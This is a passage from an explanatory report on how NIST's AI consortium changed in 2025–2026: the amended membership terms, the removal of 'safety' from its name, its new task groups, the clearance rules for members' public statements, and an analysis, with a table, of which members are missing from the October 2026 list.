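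The rule probably hurt universities and research nonprofits more than it hurt companies. A company could still benefit from better contacts or an early understanding of NIST's thinking. Academic researchers depend much more on publication, and under the rule they could spend months on a project without being able to publish the results.

Members could still announce that they had joined and comment on public drafts, which is consistent with the kinds of documents that survive. Schuett's biography gives a task force number, and BABL AI's article gives general impressions of a meeting, but neither includes a finding from a working group. This does not show that there is a large body of unpublished research, because a group that met a few times and produced little would have left much the same record.

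NIST's report on the consortium's December 2024 plenary contains no minutes, list of participants or presentations, and it is too brief to show what any smaller member contributed. In May 2026, FedScoop reported that the consortium's work was difficult to follow because NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That was a slight overstatement, since the plenary report was already public.

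NIST had promised in its FAQ for applicants that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Delaying publication could be consistent with that promise if NIST eventually released the results. There are also good reasons to withhold some details. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted in its second draft that organizations may closely guard information about how a model could help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. The same caution seems less warranted for the reporting template, which was meant to help organizations share information about how they manage risk.

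## How did the terms and the membership change in 2025 and 2026?

At the December 2024 plenary, NIST described the consortium as helping to advance AI safety and spur American innovation. President Trump took office the next month, revoked President Biden's order on AI and, on 23 January 2025, signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. By October 2026, NIST had sent members two sets of amended terms and removed "safety" from the consortium's name. By then, about 40% of the original members were no longer on its list.

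### The 2025 amendment

In March 2025 NIST sent members an amended CRADA. According to WIRED, the new text dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST sought, and added the aim of reducing ideological bias. A month later, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the president's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. Whitford added that NIST had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics, but that such tensions were not new there.

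NIST's current call for members, updated on 20 October 2026, keeps the shorter list of skills, with 11 areas of expertise compared with 17 in the 2023 notice. The list no longer includes AI safety, responsible AI, trustworthy AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming or socio-technical methods, and its only addition is security vulnerabilities. Psychometrics and economic analysis remain, so a psychology department could apply much as before. A civil-rights group would now have to present its knowledge of discrimination as expertise in governance or testing. The call does not mention ideological bias.

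The administration argued that Biden's policy had brought politics into AI. In its 2024 platform, quoted by The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, the Republican Party accused Biden of imposing "radical left-wing ideas" on AI development and promised an approach "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". In July 2025, Trump barred federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias (Michigan Public, 2025). His order counted diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism" as such bias, and described them as a threat to reliable AI. Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". The order applies to government purchasing, not to membership of a NIST consortium, but it shows what the administration meant by bias.

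Critics thought the administration was imposing an ideology of its own. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, and likened the policy to censorship. EFF, a digital-rights organization, objected that the plan also targeted measures against racial and gender bias in AI output, which developers had failed to solve in more than a decade. Both were responding to the wider policy, not the consortium's contract.

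Their objection still matters for a body that works on measurement. Both sides say they want unbiased systems but disagree about what should count as bias in a test. A fairness researcher can check whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Testing for ideological bias requires a neutral position to measure from, and people do not agree on where that is for disputed political questions.

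Members had little room to bargain over the new terms. Under the 2023 template, NIST could end a membership at once if the member did not sign an amendment, so members had no right to stay on the old terms. There is no public record of NIST using this power in 2025.

### A new name and six task groups

NIST renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026, about a year after the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop called the announcement the first news of the consortium in some time. It traced the change to the AI Action Plan, which had recommended using the consortium to develop measurement science that would promote AI. NIST said some earlier work would continue, but the consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. The new aims included promoting the use of American AI systems.

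Six task groups replaced the five working groups:

- **Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft** covers ways to establish whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. A "zero draft" is an early but thorough text that NIST hands to private standards bodies to develop.
- **Annotation for AI Risks & Validity** supports a toolkit for NIST's programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
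- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations**, or BENGAL, works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It looks for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence.
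- **AI Documentation Cards** prepares templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and Biological Security** restarts a group from the consortium's first period.

Several of these suit the smaller members. Standards bodies know how to turn a zero draft into a finished standard, and universities have experience in evaluation methods. The documentation templates have a similar purpose to the reporting template that members presented in December 2024. BENGAL is the only group with "bias" in its name, but its stated goals include misinformation and not discrimination. The administration had told NIST to delete misinformation from the risk framework, so the policy against certain words did not remove every subject they refer to.

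Red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have their own groups. Work on synthetic content may continue in another form, because PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, lists the authentication of digital content among the consortium's focus areas, along with privacy engineering, health care, law enforcement and agriculture. PolicyRisk also notes that NIST may set up separate groups for national-security research and choose their members at its sole discretion, so consortium members would not be guaranteed a place.

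In its May 2026 notice, NIST (2026) said it would accept letters from prospective members continuously and review them at regular intervals, probably twice a year. Foreign organizations may apply, and the agency screens each applicant before offering a contract. Outsiders can see less of the terms than they could in 2023, when NIST published its contract template. It now promises the template to "qualifying applicants" and the full list of the consortium's activities to members.

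Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had another amendment to sign. The notice said NIST "may" ask them to sign it, while the announcement said they "must". By late July, according to NIST's FAQ, the agency had sent drafts to all original members "with active CRADAs".

NIST also requires members to name in the contract everyone who takes part, even informally or briefly. A new team member can't take part until another amendment is signed, and NIST planned to process those amendments only after the current round. This is inconvenient for any organization, but especially for a university laboratory whose students change each year or a nonprofit that loses its only AI specialist.

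NIST expected activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, but the public activity since then has been administrative. On 20 October the agency updated the membership list and the call for members, which now invites organizations to help develop "super intelligence". NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), uses the same term. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that President Trump told federal agencies on 29 September to use the term for AI in general, without changing AI's legal definition. The new wording therefore does not mean that the consortium has turned to machines more capable than people.

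### What members may say in public

When FAS joined the consortium in 2024, it said that it wanted safety to keep pace with rapid advances in AI. In *FPF Joins the NIST Artificial Intelligence Safety Consortium*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said it was honoured to be included, cited its record on responsible data practices, and described the consortium as "laying the foundation for AI safety across the world". In May 2026, NIST used a very similar sentence about the old consortium, but ended it with "a foundation for global AI metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement).

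The amended CRADA limits members' public statements about the consortium to one approved text. Under that text, a member may say that it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science to promote the "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The text also states that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products under the consortium, and refers readers to the two Federal Register notices. NIST writes in the FAQ, "Any further public statements should not be made." It promises "appropriate action" against members that go further, but does not explain what that would be. Members may share social media posts about the consortium only if NIST published them first.

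An organization that wants to publish an opinion article must send the draft to NIST, whose staff will have the public affairs office "review and clear" it. NIST does not specify which articles this covers. The contract restricts statements about the consortium, so the rule probably does not apply to everything a member writes about AI. A cautious organization might still submit more than it has to, or decide the article is not worth the trouble.

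NIST reasonably wants to stop companies from using their membership as a mark of approval for a product, and a fixed text with a disclaimer does that. But the rule restricts much more than advertising. BABL AI's interview with its consultant about the 2024 plenary and EPIC's offer, in its 2024 comments, to discuss those comments with NIST through the consortium would not fit within the approved text.

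The restriction is a bigger problem for advocacy groups than for most companies. A software company can take part quietly and still benefit from what it learns. An advocacy group answers to supporters, funders and the people it represents, who may want to know what it has achieved and why it is working with an administration whose AI policy it opposes. Under the approved text, the group can tell them that it is a member, but not that it objected to a proposal or that NIST ignored its advice.

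The FAQ does not forbid members to criticize NIST's public drafts, so an organization such as CDT could presumably keep submitting comments that did not mention the consortium. However, it could not then publicly use what it had seen as a member. An organization outside the consortium has less access but does not need clearance.

### Who was missing in October 2026

The October 2026 list has 190 entries. Duquesne University, the University at Albany and the University at Buffalo each appear twice, and Beckman Coulter and its parent company, Danaher, are both listed. Another entry, "Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (KPMG LLP)", seems to merge a health insurer with an unrelated accounting firm. Allowing for these, the consortium had about 187 members.

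Of the 224 members on NIST's February 2024 list, 135 were still listed and 89 were not. The table uses the same categories as the breakdown of the original membership. It counts Kaiser and KPMG as present and renamed members as the same organization.

| Type of member | February 2024 | Missing in October 2026 | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-rights, labour, digital-rights and community groups | 12 | 8 | 67% |
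| Standards, open-source and professional bodies | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Think tanks, research institutes and other nonprofits | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Public bodies | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Companies and hospital groups | 118 | 53 | 45% |
| Universities and their centres | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| Trade associations and industry coalitions | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| AI safety research groups | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **224** | **89** | **40%** |

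The rights and community groups had the highest rate of loss. EPIC, UnidosUS, the Leadership Conference Education Fund and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute are missing, as are four smaller organizations. CDT, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI and the Hispanic Tech and Telecommunications Partnership remain. The group is small, so a few decisions change the percentage a lot. At the overall rate, it would have lost about five members instead of eight. Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum, which joined after February 2024, partly offset the loss.

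All seven AI safety research groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, stayed on the list even though the consortium's name no longer includes "safety". Their work on testing what models can do still fits the consortium's emphasis on measurement. SecureBio, counted here among the other nonprofits, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific both work on biological risk and are missing from the list, although NIST has restarted the group on chemical and biological security. The new members include Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA.

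Stanford, Princeton, New York University, the University of Southern California and the Atlanta University Center are missing. California's technology department is also gone, but Kansas's remains. Among the open-source groups, EleutherAI, Common Crawl and the Free Software Foundation are no longer members, but LF AI & Data still is.

Some large companies disappeared too, including Accenture, Databricks, Pfizer and Visa. By a rough count, a little over a quarter of the large companies are missing, compared with just over half of the startups and small specialist firms. BABL AI is one of the missing small firms.

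### Why members disappeared

Most of the losses probably came after December 2024. NIST reported almost as many members that month as it had signed agreements by September, which means that few signatories could have left by then. Membership later fell from more than 290 to about 187, a net loss of more than 100. This reasoning fails if the December figure was a count of all the agreements NIST had ever signed. Even if it holds, both amendments came during this period, and without a membership list dated between them, their effects can't be separated.

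Refusal to sign would explain some of the pattern. NIST could remove members that did not accept an amendment, and rights groups had the clearest reasons to object, first to the loss of fairness from the skills list and then to the limits on public statements. But no missing member is known to have publicly refused. Visa and Pfizer are missing although they had no obvious reason to object to a programme of innovation and adoption, while Queer in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which had more reason to object, are still listed. Being listed does not prove that they signed, because NIST does not explain whether the list includes members still considering the amendment.

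Unfinished paperwork probably explains a few of the absences. Three of the five organizations that NIST marked as provisional in February 2024 are missing: the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Lucid Privacy Group and Stability AI. They may never have completed their first contract. More recently, NIST told members whose amendment named the wrong principal investigator, the person who leads a member's research, to request a new draft instead of signing. A member waiting for that correction could have dropped off the October list without deciding to leave.

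Other agreements may have lapsed. NIST said it had sent the 2026 amendment to members with active CRADAs, which implies that some contracts were no longer active by July. Renewing or amending a contract takes little effort for an organization with a legal department, which may help explain why universities, trade associations and large companies mostly stayed, while small firms and volunteer-run projects left more often. Some members may also have decided, after a long period with little visible activity, that membership was not worth the fee and the staff time. The AI safety groups are an exception among the small organizations, but few other members had work so close to the consortium's own.

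Some organizations had closed or been acquired. Benefits Data Trust closed in 2024. Deloitte took over Gryphon Scientific's business that year, and Cisco bought Robust Intelligence. Both buyers are still members. These cases are unrelated to the new terms, but they account for only a handful of the 89.

Changes inside a university can also look like a departure. The University of Oklahoma used to have two entries, one of them for its weather institute, and now has one for the whole university. FedScoop reported that the National Science Foundation had declined to renew the institute's funding for another five years. The university is still a member, but the single entry does not show whether the weather researchers still take part. NIST's list also has enough duplicates and garbled names that an entry could be missing by mistake.

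Several of these explanations could account for EPIC's absence. The group has kept trying to influence NIST, and joined a coalition that commented publicly on the agency's guidance for AI benchmarks. The coalition asked for separate benchmarks in fields such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice, where a system that performs well on average can still discriminate.
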